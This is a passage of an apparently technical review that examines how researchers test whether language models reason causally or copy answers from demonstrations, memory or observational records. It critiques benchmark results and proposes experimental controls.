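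The second case is closer to what happened for most of the models. Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini lost between 6 and 11 points on the original wording. If the smallest loss was 6 points and the largest 11, the three models lost at least 23 points in total. But the gaps for these three models and Llama 3.1 8B narrowed by only 18 points in total. Unless Llama improved by at least 5 points on the original wording, the four models' average accuracy on renamed questions must also have fallen. The narrower gaps alone would suggest that the demonstrations had helped the models.

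Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on renamed questions rose from 58.4% to 72.2%. Yu and Zhou's reported averages imply that its accuracy on the original wording also rose, from 65.0% to about 69%, so the gap changed from 6.6 points to about −3.4. The average of 1.4 points combines this model's improvement with the others' losses, so a study has to report both accuracies for every model.

It is less clear what Qwen2.5-14B learned from the five demonstrations. In the main test, without demonstrations, it answered "no" to 83% of the intervention questions in their original wording. If half of the correct answers were "yes", a model that answered "no" that often could score at most 67%. Three of the demonstrations had the answer "yes", which may have led the model to answer "no" less often. This explanation is less convincing for the larger gain on renamed questions, because the model had answered "no"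 to only 64% of those.

The model might also have learned to compare percentages. In one CLadder question, an alarm rings for 66% of people who drink coffee and 42% of people who don't, and the model has to decide whether drinking coffee makes the alarm more likely to ring. The correct answer is "yes", and a model can get it by checking which number is larger. This shortcut works equally well with placeholders, but it would fail on the confounder version of the sorvel problem, where comparing the totals gives the wrong answer.

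Rerunning the experiment with random and reversed answers in the demonstrations would show whether pairing each question with its correct answer mattered. Putting demonstrations with placeholder names before both versions of the test questions would show whether the familiar names in the demonstrations mattered.

### Deduction and pattern copying

Roy, M and colleagues (2025) compared demonstrations with fine-tuning in *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*. Encoders such as BERT process a whole text at once, while decoders such as GPT process it from left to right. Roy and colleagues expected encoders to be better at combining facts from different parts of a prompt, so they fine-tuned several encoder-based models and one small decoder on 40,000 examples. They tested other decoders without fine-tuning, giving them either no demonstrations or five.

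Despite the title, the task is logical deduction, with no interventions or confounders. In a typical problem, Batman is kind and generous, anyone kind and generous is helpful, and anyone helpful is friendly. The model must decide whether it follows that Batman is friendly. A second version replaces words such as "kind" with strings of random characters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

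| Model | Real words | Random characters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93 | 65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64 | 65 |
| Flan-T5, fine-tuned encoder-decoder | 76 | 54 |
| BART, fine-tuned encoder-decoder | 74 | 55 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned decoder | 73 | 53 |
| BERT, fine-tuned encoder | 71 | 61 |

Five demonstrations raised accuracy by only about 0.5 points on average. Roy and colleagues conclude that demonstrations alone are not an effective way to get causal reasoning from a model, and they recommend fine-tuned encoders where cost matters. Their results show that five examples did little for these models on this task, although GPT-5 already had perfect accuracy and could not improve.

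The scores of about 65% may also be no better than a model would get by always answering "cannot be deduced". Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-1.7B scored 65% with real words, although it gave a usable answer only 6% of the time. Roy and colleagues recorded failed calls as "cannot be deduced", so that is apparently the correct answer to around 65% of the questions. If the proportion was similar in the version with random characters, neither Claude Opus 4.1's 65% there nor its 66% with five demonstrations is evidence of deduction.

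Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, tested whether models can follow a pattern in the prompt that they could not have memorised. They used sequences of random tokens that almost certainly never appeared in the training text. In the simplest task, the prompt contains ten tokens followed by an eleventh, then repeats the first ten. Pythia-12B, an open research model, supplied the eleventh token 99.9% of the time, so it must have been using the prompt rather than its memory of similar text.

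Inserting ten random tokens into the middle of the sequence, and different ones when it was repeated, made the pattern harder to detect and cut the same model's accuracy sharply, to 70.7%. In another task, the demonstrations showed lists of four tokens, each followed by the token from one fixed position. Pythia-12B chose correctly 78% of the time when the rule was to repeat the first token, 90% for the last, and 22% for the second, which is no better than picking one of the four at random. Pythia models were also worse at completing sequences of rarer tokens. Niu and colleagues conclude that learning from demonstrations goes beyond memorised text but is not a general algorithm that works on any symbols.

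None of these tasks involves causes, but the results affect how to build a causal test. Invented names keep a model from recalling an answer from training, but it can still copy one from the demonstrations. If a test replaces common words with very rare strings, the model may copy less simply because the strings are rare, so a lower copy rate would not show that the model had started to reason.

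## Supplying a similar solved problem whose answer no longer applies

The most direct way to test whether a model copies answers is to give it a solved problem that looks like the question but differs in the one fact that decides the answer. For example, a prompt could contain the confounder version of the sorvel problem with its answer, "yes", and then ask the mediator version, whose answer is "no". Unlike a demonstration with a reversed label, the solved problem is correct, so it misleads only a model that carries the answer over to a problem with a different causal graph.

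A wrong answer to this prompt doesn't prove copying, because the model might have answered "yes" without the demonstration. Researchers therefore need to separately vary whether the demonstration's wording resembles the question's and whether its causal structure matches.

### Wording and structure

In this table, the question is always the mediator version of the sorvel problem. Tamrin is another invented drug, and the shop problems ask whether a discount brings customers back. The copier repeats a demonstration's answer if the demonstration is worded like the question. Otherwise, it answers as it would without a demonstration.

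| Wording | Structure | Key sentence in the demonstration | Its answer | Copier | Causal reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Same | "Taking tamrin influenced patients' brennol levels." | no | no | no |
| Similar | Different | "Patients' brennol levels influenced whether they took tamrin." | yes | **yes** | no |
| Different | Same | "Getting a discount influenced what customers bought." | no | usual answer | no |
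| Different | Different | "What customers bought influenced whether they got a discount." | yes | usual answer | no |

Suppose a model gets 90% of such questions right when the demonstration matches in both wording and structure, and 40% when only the wording matches. With the shop demonstrations, which are worded differently, it scores 70% when the structure matches and 65% when it doesn't. A mismatched structure lowers accuracy by 50 points when the wording is similar and by 5 points when it is different, so the similar wording accounts for 45 points of the larger drop. Accuracy would fall sharply in both cases if the model copied every demonstration's answer, and would not fall at all if it reasoned causally.

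In this simple form, a demonstration with the same structure also has the same answer. Changing the numbers in some demonstrations would separate the two. If tamrin raised brennol levels only slightly, it could help patients overall, and the answer would be "yes" with the same structure. Researchers also need a condition without a demonstration, because even a correct demonstration can lower accuracy. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) attributes such losses to demonstrations whose inputs differ in kind from the question's.

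Asking for the two recovery rates shows whether the model copied the demonstration's answer or its method. Suppose the demonstration has the confounder structure and 30% of its patients have high brennol, so its correct rates are 75% and 65%. For the mediator question, the correct rates are 50% with sorvel and 70% without. A model that copies the demonstration's answer will give 75% and 65%, while one that copies its method will adjust the new table for brennol and get 65% and 55%. Both would answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question, so the rates are needed to distinguish them.

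### Stored answers in an agent's memory

Some AI agents store past questions with their answers and add them to the prompt when a similar question comes up. This can give a model an outdated solved problem even when nobody has planned a test. *Understanding and Mitigating Inference-Time Overreliance Using Agentic Memory* (Tang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on two models, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-5.6 Luna, with four memory systems.

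One of their examples is about citrus and scurvy. In the stored problem, eating citrus (X) affects scurvy (Y), and a genotype affects both. Scurvy occurs in 72% of people who eat citrus and 41% of those who don't. The stored answer to whether citrus increases the chance of scurvy is "yes". The new question keeps the graph but supplies interventional probabilities:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.38

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.41

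Eating citrus now lowers the chance of scurvy by 3 points, so the correct answer is "no". The model answered "no" without the stored problem in its prompt, but "yes" when the prompt included the whole stored problem.

The example shows how tempting an old answer can be, but the stored "yes" was never justified, because the 72% and 41% are observational and the genotype confounds them. Both pairs of figures could describe the same population, in which case the stored answer was wrong even for the original question. The correct answer to the new question also matches common knowledge, so a model could get it right just by recalling that citrus prevents scurvy.

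By contrast, Tang and colleagues built the scored pairs from CLadder questions with the same story, graph and type of question, changing only some of the numbers. These pairs therefore test whether a model redoes the calculation, but not whether it would notice a reversed arrow or a switch from observation to intervention.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the stored answer no longer applied. The memory system is Mem0, which retrieves entries from an index.

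| Added to the question | Qwen3.8-27B | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.2 | 58.4 |
| Stored problems with their answers | 46.6 | 45.5 |
| The same, with an instruction to give priority to the current question | 61.3 | 58.8 |
| Stored problems without their answers | 61.0 | 58.4 |
| Stored problems trimmed by MemTrim | 63.5 | 64.9 |

Memory raised Qwen's error rate from 38.8% to 53.4%. It changed 16.9% of all answers from right to wrong and 2.3% from wrong to right. There were only two possible answers and the stored one was always wrong, so Qwen gave the stored answer roughly 53.4% of the time with the memory and 38.8% of the time without it.

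Removing the stored answers undid almost all of the damage, which is strong evidence that the answers caused it and not the extra text. Tang and colleagues' more selective method, MemTrim, splits each stored problem into separate facts, removes those that the new question repeats or contradicts, and drops the stored answer if a fact it depends on has changed.

The instruction worked about as well as removing the answers, so both models could largely avoid using the stored answer when told to. They don't seem to have copied blindly even without the instruction. Where the stored answer still applied, memory raised Qwen's accuracy from 60.1% to 79.6%. If Qwen had repeated the stored answer on a fixed share of questions, that share would need to be 49% to explain this gain, but only 24% to explain the loss in the table. Qwen apparently relied on stored answers more when they fitted the new question.

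Without memory, both models also scored not far above chance, well below current reasoning models' scores on CLadder. A stronger model might lose less accuracy when given an old answer, because it could solve more of the problems without relying on that answer.

Tang and colleagues also varied how much of the stored problem the new question repeated, using two other benchmarks about changed facts and logical arguments. Memory had little effect when the overlap was small, did the most harm when it was partial, and helped when it was nearly complete. The benefit at near-complete overlap follows from the design, because increasing the overlap gradually restored the facts that made the stored answer correct.

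### Copied steps

A model can also copy part of a solution. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before answering. For each question, the researchers retrieved similar problems with full solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and gave them to the models as demonstrations. One demonstration cut accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by roughly 6 to 16%, and three cut it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one demonstration cut accuracy by 1 to 5% and three cut it by 4 to 8%.

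The researchers offer two explanations, that models copy steps almost word for word from problems that look similar and that they fail to pick up methods that would carry over. The evidence for copying is a handful of cases, the main one flawed, and the researchers did not measure how often models copy. In that main case, the example task was to form two four-digit numbers from the digits 1 to 8 with the smallest possible difference, and the solution split the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The test question was about arranging the same digits into a number divisible by 22. The model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions each add up to 18, which the researchers present as a mistaken copy.

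The conclusion is correct. The eight digits add up to 36, and in a number divisible by 11, the two sums of alternating digits must differ by a multiple of 11. The difference must also be even, because the total is. A difference of 22 would make the smaller sum 7, but four different nonzero digits add up to at least 10. So the difference is zero, and each sum is 18. The model may have copied that number, but this step can't have made its answer wrong.

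Length could also explain some of the losses. The demonstrated reasoning for AIME averaged more than 6,000 tokens, and the study had no equally long demonstrations on unrelated problems. Removing the demonstration after the model had written its reasoning but before it answered recovered some of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the demonstration affected both the reasoning and the final answer.

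Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, found that more worked examples can help reasoning models. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry problems rose from 66.2% with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128. The comparison starts at 16 examples, so a few could still be worse than none.

Chung and colleagues also compared the demonstrations most similar to each question with the least similar ones. Across five models, the most similar ones led to worse results on geometry, number theory and detective stories, but better results on sorting bank customers' messages by topic. Similar messages usually belong to the same topic, while similar geometry problems may need different methods. In their example, the question is about a right-angled triangle with a line drawn from the right angle to the longest side. The retrieved problem is also about right-angled triangles, but its solution uses a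 fixed ratio of sides that doesn't apply to the question. These results support varying wording and structure separately, though Chung and colleagues varied only the wording and none of their tasks was causal.

Copied steps are harder to count than copied answers. *Contextual Drag* (2026) measures copying in puzzles where the goal is to make 24 from given numbers. It represents each solution as a tree of calculations and counts the edits needed to turn one tree into another. When the prompt contained a faulty attempt, the models' new solutions were closer to that attempt than solutions written from scratch were. For causal questions, a similar measure could compare the variables the model adjusts for with those adjusted for in the demonstration.

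### The same structure in a new puzzle

A demonstration with the same structure as the problem but different wording should help a model that can transfer causal knowledge. *Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a puzzle that has seven levers and a door. Pushing the right two levers in the right order opens the door, and the player has 30 attempts to find three solutions. In one version, a single lever unlocks three others, while in the other, any of three levers unlocks a fourth.

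The researchers gave four models all three solutions to an earlier puzzle with the same graph but different lever positions. The table shows the models' average number of attempts alongside human figures from a 2018 study.

| | Without an earlier puzzle | With an earlier puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | 13.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.8 | 17.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 15.7 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.1 | 7.3 |
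| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.4 | 17.3 |

Only Gemini's overall improvement was statistically significant. People found their first solution significantly faster, but no model did. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the models lack portable causal knowledge. However, the old graph doesn't show which levers matter in the new puzzle, so even a perfect reasoner might gain little before finding one solution. After the first solution, the graph is very useful, and the average number of further attempts Gemini needed to find its second fell from 3.3 to 1.1.

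The experiment did not test an earlier puzzle with a different graph. Gemini might have improved just as much after seeing any three solutions, for example by learning that solutions tend to share a lever. Testing a mismatched puzzle would show whether the shared structure mattered.

### Opposite answers in training and test

CausalFlip, a February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, applies the idea to fine-tuning. It pairs questions about the same three events, putting one question from each pair in the training set and the other in the test set. In one pair, the monsoon season increases both umbrella sales and traffic jams. The answer to "Will the increase of umbrella sales cause traffic jams during monsoon season?" is "no", but the answer to whether the monsoon causes both is "yes". Other pairs use the same question forms with a different causal structure, which reverses the answers,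 so a model can't infer the answer from the form alone.

The only model tested was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 3 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 1,000 test questions of each kind. In a chain, one event causes a second, which causes a third.

| Training | Confounder | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 | 61.2 | 62.9 |
| Answers only | 52.4 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
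| Reasoning steps and answers | 89.2 | 69.0 | 85.6 |
| Reasoning steps, gradually dropped from the training objective | 90.0 | 75.7 | 84.9 |

After answer-only training, the model scored 52.4% on confounder questions, almost the same as before training, so it seems to have learned very little. Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores after this training to a reliance on similar wording, but a model that copied the answer to the matching training question would get every test question wrong.

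The reasoning steps helped a great deal, but the model may have learned them as templates. For the monsoon pair, the supplied text says that no directed path leads from umbrella sales to traffic jams and that adjusting for the monsoon closes the back door. Training therefore reveals the causal structure of events that also appear in the test, and the model could remember that structure and attach the stock phrase that goes with it. Testing it on events absent from training would show whether it learned something more general. The improvement also seems somewhat fragile, since accuracy on confounder questions fell from 89.2% to 69.9% when the researchers put an irrelevant passage before the reasoning steps in the training examples.

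CausalFlip's pairs could also be turned into prompts, with one question and its answer as the demonstration and the other question as the test. A model that copied the demonstration's answer would score 0%, but one that always gave the opposite answer would score 100%. Half of the prompts should therefore have an equally similar demonstration whose answer still applies. The prompts should also state the causal graph's arrows, which the original questions leave out.

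### The same evidence for a different claim

*Same Evidence, Different Target* (Kong and Li, July 2026) keeps the evidence in each pair word for word the same and changes the causal claim it is supposed to bear on. In one pair, researchers send randomly chosen households a letter about installing a smart meter, and use the letters to estimate how meters affect electricity use. This works only if the letters affect electricity use solely through the meters. The evidence is that the letters cut electricity use by 4.6% even in homes that couldn't install a meter, because the letters included tips on saving energy.

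This evidence challenges the claim that the letters have no effect through the tips. It is not evidence about whether they have an effect by pressuring landlords to renovate. The correct label is therefore "Challenges" for the claim about tips and "Wrong Target" for the one about landlords. In other pairs, the evidence supports one of the claims. A model that reacts only to how favourable the evidence sounds will give both claims the same label and fail the pair.

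The benchmark has 49 pairs of prompts. Two reviewers who had not seen the answer key agreed with each other on 95 of the 98. Kong and Li tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but mainly examined their internal activity rather than their answers. They trained a simple classifier on 144 other prompts to predict the correct label from a model's activity after it had read the prompt. The classifier got both labels right for 21 pairs with Qwen2.5-7B, 21 with Qwen3-8B and 18 with Llama 3.1 8B.

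Qwen2.5-7B's preferred answers were right for only 4 pairs, and random choice among the four options would get about 3 right. The model's activity therefore contained information that its answers hardly reflected. As Kong and Li acknowledge, this doesn't show that the model uses the information when it writes an answer.

When they removed the evidence from the prompt, the classifier got no pairs right, so it was not relying on the claims alone. It also got none right from the evidence alone, but no classifier could, because the two prompts in each pair are then identical.

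A model could still take a shortcut by choosing "Wrong Target" whenever the claim and the evidence have few words in common. In the smart-meter pair, the evidence and the claim it challenges both mention conservation tips, while the other claim mentions landlords. Kong and Li's word-based classifier got only 4 pairs right, but it used the words in the prompt as a whole and didn't directly compare the claim with the evidence. A better pair would mention the tips in both claims, for example if one of them were about whether the tips changed the households' gas use.

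## Supplying observational and experimental records

The examples in a prompt can also be raw data, such as a list of what each patient took and whether they recovered. These records may come from ordinary practice, an experiment, or both. If confounding makes the association and the causal effect have opposite signs, the model's answer shows which records it followed.

The confounder version of the sorvel problem can be used here if the prompt leaves out brennol. Among patients whose doctors chose the treatment, 50% recovered with sorvel and 70% without it. In a trial that assigned sorvel by coin toss, about 65% would recover with it and 55% without it. The question is still whether more patients would recover if everyone took sorvel. The table applies when there are enough records to make chance unimportant.

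| Records in the prompt | Model that prefers observational records | Model that pools all records | Causal reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational only | no | no | cannot tell |
| Trial only | yes | yes | yes |
| Equal numbers of both | no | no | yes |
| Three times as many from the trial | no | yes | yes |

When there are equal numbers of trial and ordinary-practice records, pooling them gives recovery rates of 57.5% with sorvel and 62.5% without it. A model that pools the records therefore answers "no", as does a model that ignores the trial. The last row distinguishes these models, because the 10-point gain in the trial outweighs the 20-point loss in ordinary practice once there are more than twice as many trial records.

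### Three kinds of prompt in 50 artificial worlds

Xun (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Evidence-Type Competition*, using small transformers trained from scratch. A program generated artificial "worlds" with 5 to 12 variables each. In the 50 test worlds, a hidden confounder makes X and Y negatively correlated, although raising X raises Y. In one sampled world, the correlation is −0.86 and the effect of X on Y is +0.53.

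Xun trained a separate model for each of three kinds of prompt: four observational records, four intervention records, in which the program had set X itself, or a mixture of four observational and two intervention records. Each model predicted Y for five values of do(X), from −1 to 1. Xun fitted a line through the five predictions and classified the answer as correct if the slope was above 0.05, reversed if it was below −0.05, and flat otherwise.

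| Records in the prompt | Correct | Flat | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Mixed | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Intervention only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

Four observational records with a hidden confounder don't reveal the effect, so the 29 reversals in the top row are not failures of reasoning. In the middle row, the model got the direction wrong in 19 worlds even though the prompts contained usable evidence. The differences between the three rows were statistically significant in paired tests on the 50 worlds.

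Xun raised the share of training questions about interventions from 0 to 100% for models that read only observational records. The predicted response more than doubled in size, but its direction stayed wrong.

The three models in the table differ in both their training records and their test prompts, so the table can't show which caused the reversals. Xun therefore took the model trained on mixed records and removed the observational ones from its prompts. The model then answered correctly in 7 of 9 measured worlds. Its average slope was 56% of the true slope, compared with 55% in the same worlds for the model trained only on intervention records. Xun concludes that the model already had the ability and that the observational records in its prompts suppressed it.

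A result of 7 out of 9 worlds is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 40% and 97%, but two larger tests on the same model point in the same direction. In the first, Xun put four intervention records in each prompt and varied the number of observational records. The model answered correctly in 31 of 37 worlds with one observational record, 22 with two and 17 with four. In the second, on 33 worlds, the model answered correctly in 16 with the world's own observational records, 20 with their values shuffled, 21 with records from a different world and 25 with zeros in place of the values.

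A model that draws one line through all the records, without distinguishing observational records from intervention records, would also produce most of this. Zeros would hardly tilt that line, shuffled values would flatten it, and the world's own observational records would pull it downwards. But such a model should improve when it gets more intervention records, and Xun reports no improvement from doubling them from two to four. The counts were again 18, 13 and 19, and the average slope was the same to three decimal places. Such a close match is surprising for two different sets of prompts, so it would be worth checking that the doubling took effect.

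### How often a perfect reader gets the direction wrong

Each record is one random draw, so even a model that reads the records perfectly will sometimes get the direction of the effect wrong. For example, in a sorvel trial with 20 patients in each group, fewer patients would recover with the drug than without it about 21% of the time by chance.

Xun calls the error rate of a perfect reader the noise floor and measured it by simulation. The simulated reader fitted the best line to four intervention records and got the sign wrong 26% of the time when each question had one set of records. Averaging the predictions over several sets reduced the error rate to 17% with two sets, 12% with four and 9% with eight. All the counts in the table come from averages over eight sets.

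At a 9% error rate, a perfect reader would reverse about 4.5 of the 50 worlds. The model with only intervention records reversed 4, which noise alone can explain. Without averaging, a perfect reader would have reversed about 13, and a researcher might have looked for what made those worlds misleading.

The floor for the mixed prompts should be somewhat higher, because they had only two intervention records instead of the simulation's four. Halving the records is roughly like halving the number of sets, which suggests a floor of about 12%, or 6 worlds out of 50, still far below 19.

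Researchers testing a commercial language model need to run the same check first. They can have a simple program analyse only the trial records in each prompt and count how often the program gets the direction wrong. They should also report single answers alongside averages, since most people ask a question only once.

### A habit of answering "up"

The effect of X on Y is positive in every test world, and according to Xun it was also positive in every training world. A model that always predicted an increase would therefore get all 50 worlds right without reading anything.

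Xun found some evidence of this habit after converting problems from CLadder into the models' symbols. The true effect was negative in 27 of these problems. The model trained on intervention records got the sign wrong in 24 of them, and the one trained on mixed records got it wrong in 25. Noise explains only part of this, because a perfect reader would have gotten the sign wrong between 19% and 45% of the time.

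This makes the removal test harder to interpret. Taking out the observational records may have let the model use the intervention records, as Xun argues, or it may only have removed the evidence that was pushing the model from its usual answer, "up", towards "down".

Some evidence suggests that the models did more than guess "up". A model trained with no records at all predicted almost no effect, so guessing "up" alone doesn't seem to produce steep slopes. Xun also retrained the models on worlds with effects in both directions. With only intervention records, the retrained model's average slope was 74% of the true one in worlds like those it had trained on, so a transformer can learn to read the direction from such records. With mixed records, the average was −6%. Both retrained models still leaned towards positive answers on the CLadder problems.

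The removal test should be repeated with the retrained mixed model, using equal numbers of positive and negative effects. In the sorvel example, half the prompts could describe a drug that looks helpful in ordinary practice but harms patients in the trial.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to larger models. When Xun repeated the comparison with 0.93 billion parameters instead of 26 million, the model with mixed records reversed 14 of the 44 worlds in which it gave a usable answer, compared with 3 of 50 for the model with only intervention records. But the intervention-only model was correct in only 14 worlds and gave a flat answer in 33. All of these models were trained on sequences of 41 symbols, with no ordinary language. A commercial model's training data includes many explanations of why trials are more reliable than observation, so it might handle the same mixture very differently.

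Models that forecast time series, which are not language models, have a similar problem. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (Bai, 2026) tested four of them on predicting how much an outcome would change if someone raised a control variable by one unit. The true answer was 1. Chronos-2 gave an average of 1.72 when a confounder had influenced the control in the past data, and 0.75 when the control had varied at random. Adding example series with a randomised control raised the 0.75 to 0.90 but left the confounded estimate unchanged, so the examples did not make the model adjust for confounding. Further training on randomised series worked much better, reducing the gap between the two estimates by up to 83%.

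### Patient records given to commercial models

Tests of commercial models have mostly supplied one type of record at a time, and it is not always clear that the models used the records. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave three models lists of 20 to 100 patients in which recovery was equally common with and without a treatment. The models rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the correct rating was 0. The average ratings were 76 for GPT-4o mini, 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

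Invented treatments did not get lower ratings than real ones, so recall of familiar drugs doesn't explain the errors. The scale might explain them, because the correct answer was the lowest value available and, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge, models may avoid extreme values. They also gave the models no lists in which the treatment helped or harmed. A model that rates every treatment at 50 could therefore get the same average as one that reads the list but overestimates weak effects. Adding such lists would show whether the ratings follow the data.

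*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* includes a small test that varied the data. The researchers gave three models records in which a drink either improved or damaged health, and named the drink either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar".

| Name of the drink | Effect in the data | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthPlus | beneficial | beneficial | beneficial | beneficial |
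| UltraSugar | beneficial | harmful | harmful | beneficial |
| HealthPlus | harmful | beneficial | beneficial | beneficial |
| UltraSugar | harmful | harmful | harmful | beneficial |

GPT-4o and Gemini answered according to the name, while Claude called the drink beneficial every time. Each model got two of the four answers right, and none changed its answer when the data changed. Four cases can illustrate this behavior but are too few to measure it reliably.

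Part of the difficulty may be arithmetic, since each dataset in the benchmark has more than 500 rows. When the models could write code to analyse the data, scores on confounding and selection problems rose from 17% to 47% for GPT-4.1 and from 41% to 62% for OpenAI's o4-mini. Some smaller models did worse because their code often failed. As with the sorvel problem, it is therefore safer to give the model a finished table or let it use code.

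### Demonstrations of experiments

A prompt can also show a model how to run experiments and then let it run its own. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues tried this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text.

The objects in the task differ in colour, shape and texture. In each round, the reward goes to the object that is unique in one of these features, but the model isn't told which feature. The model first experiments by changing an object so that it is, say, the only square one, and checking whether it earns the reward. In the final trial, the model can no longer change anything and has to choose among objects that are each unique in a different feature.

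The prompt contained four solved rounds in which only two of the three features decided the reward, and the test used the third. Chinchilla succeeded with the new feature when the demonstrations included explanations and step-by-step reasoning and it could write its own during the test. Without them, it had some success when one of the first two features decided the reward, but did not generalise to the third. Explanations or reasoning alone helped somewhat, but the two together worked most reliably.

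A model that just repeated the demonstrations' answers would have kept choosing by the two familiar features, so this is good evidence that Chinchilla used the results of its own experiments. But the task was small, and the researchers chose the demonstrations based on how well they worked with the two familiar features.

Lampinen and colleagues use the result to question the argument that a system trained on passively collected data can learn only associations. Experimental data remain experimental when someone reads about them in a paper, and a language model's training text contains many reports of experiments. Their test did not include the conflict that Xun studied, since Chinchilla had no misleading observational records to set aside.

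Newer models do not always benefit from being able to experiment. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 observations of four to seven unnamed variables and let them make a small number of interventions. The models then had to draw the causal graph. The table shows the F1 score for the arrows, which combines the share of submitted arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that the model found.

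| | Observations only | With interventions |
|---|---|---|
| PC, a standard algorithm | 13.6 | 42.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.1 | 31.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.6 | 22.9 |

Drawing arrows at random scores 23.6. The algorithm simply set one variable and checked which of its neighbours moved, and its large gain shows that the interventions contained useful information. Neither language model gained more than a fraction of a point, and Sonnet's score fell, although a fall of that size over 48 graphs could be due to chance. With observations only, Sonnet did better than PC, partly because PC leaves an arrow's direction open when the data do not determine it. The datasets were also small, with 15 to 50 observations each, and the models had to work from the raw numbers. Giving them statistical tools did not help, because they then ran more tests, intervened less and submitted fewer arrows.

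### Demonstrations from different causal levels

CausalARC is a set of grid puzzles in which a causal model written in code turns an input grid into an output grid. Since the code defines every variable, it can also produce the output that would have resulted from changing part of the input. In *Stress-Testing Reasoning with Causal World Models*, presented in January 2026, Maasch, Kalantari and Khezeli compared prompts containing only observational demonstrations, which are ordinary pairs of input and output grids, with prompts that alternated between observational and counterfactual demonstrations.

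On questions about counterfactual grids, 11 of 17 models did at least as well with the alternating demonstrations. The 11 include ties, which weakens the evidence that these demonstrations help. If they made no difference, about half of the untied models would still do better with them by chance, and adding the ties would push the total above half. Each model also saw only 30 prompts of each kind, so one or two answers could decide which kind produced better results.

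On the other tasks, the counterfactual demonstrations helped only 2 of 15 models identify the logical rule behind a grid and only 2 of 13 write a program for the transformation. Any benefit on the counterfactual questions may therefore come from seeing examples in the same form as the question rather than from a better grasp of the causal model. Testing models with counterfactual demonstrations from an unrelated puzzle would help distinguish these explanations, since the demonstrations would keep the form of the question without showing its causal model.

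### Recovering the mechanisms

*ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026), a benchmark released in May, asks models to write out the whole mechanism, which is harder to guess than the answer to a yes-or-no question about causal direction. Each problem contains several tables of true-or-false variables, and each table shows the results of a particular intervention. The model has to write a logical rule for every variable that others influence, such as "Y is true when R is false". A program then runs the rules under interventions that the model has not seen and checks every predicted value.

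The prompt in the easier version gives an order in which causes come before their effects, while the harder version leaves the model to work out that order. The table shows the percentage of 250 problems solved in each version.

| | Rules fit all the data shown, order given | Order hidden | Rules also predict all new interventions, order given | Order hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.2 | 62.8 | 34.4 | 29.2 |
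| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0 | 41.6 | 29.2 | 16.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.2 | 18.4 | 26.0 | 12.0 |
| Search program | 98.0 | 90.0 | 59.6 | 53.6 |

A program generated the rules, and no answer appeared in the prompt, so a model could hardly succeed by recall or copying. But a model can reason well and still fail on new interventions. The search program found rules that fitted all the data in 98% of the ordered problems, yet only 60% of its answers also predicted every new intervention. In many problems, the data must have fitted more than one set of rules, and the prompt did not indicate which was right.

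Batzoglou therefore added data to 100 of the problems until no known alternative fitted. After that, whenever a language model's rules fitted the data, they also predicted all the new interventions. The remaining difficulty was finding rules that fitted, which was still harder when the order was hidden.

Supplying a causal model made the task much easier. In one variant, the prompt gave a working set of rules and asked for a different set that also fitted the data, along with an experiment to distinguish the two. With the order hidden, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 95% of these problems, compared with 11% of the original problems, where it had to find fitting rules from scratch. The task became harder when the prompt also hid which variables had no causes among the others. GPT-5.4 then found fitting rules for 8% of the problems, while the search program did so for 95%. The models could not use tools,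 so these scores reflect both how well they can search through possible rules in writing and how well they understand interventions.

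## Controls, baselines and statistics

A control is an extra check that can rule out a non-causal explanation for a model's answers. The table applies ten common controls to the sorvel problem, where one sentence states whether brennol levels influenced treatment or treatment influenced brennol levels.

| Control | Applied to the sorvel problem | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Question without context | Ask whether sorvel helps, without the table or the brennol sentence | The model recalled or guessed the answer |
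| Context without question | Give the table and the sentence, and ask only for "yes" or "no" | The context gives the answer away, whatever the question |
| Essential facts removed | Delete the brennol sentence | The model never used that sentence |
| Irrelevant text of equal length | Replace it with a sentence about the hospital's filing system | A shorter prompt changed the answers |
| Balanced answers | Make "yes" correct for half of the questions | A preference for one answer raised the score |
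| Shuffled order | Swap the rows or columns of the table | The model relied on a number's position |
| Several phrasings | Ask the question in five different ways | The result depends on one wording |
| One-answer check | Count how often the model answers "yes" | The model gives the same answer to everything |
| Reasoning on and off | Run the same prompts in both modes | The model failed only because it had to answer at once |
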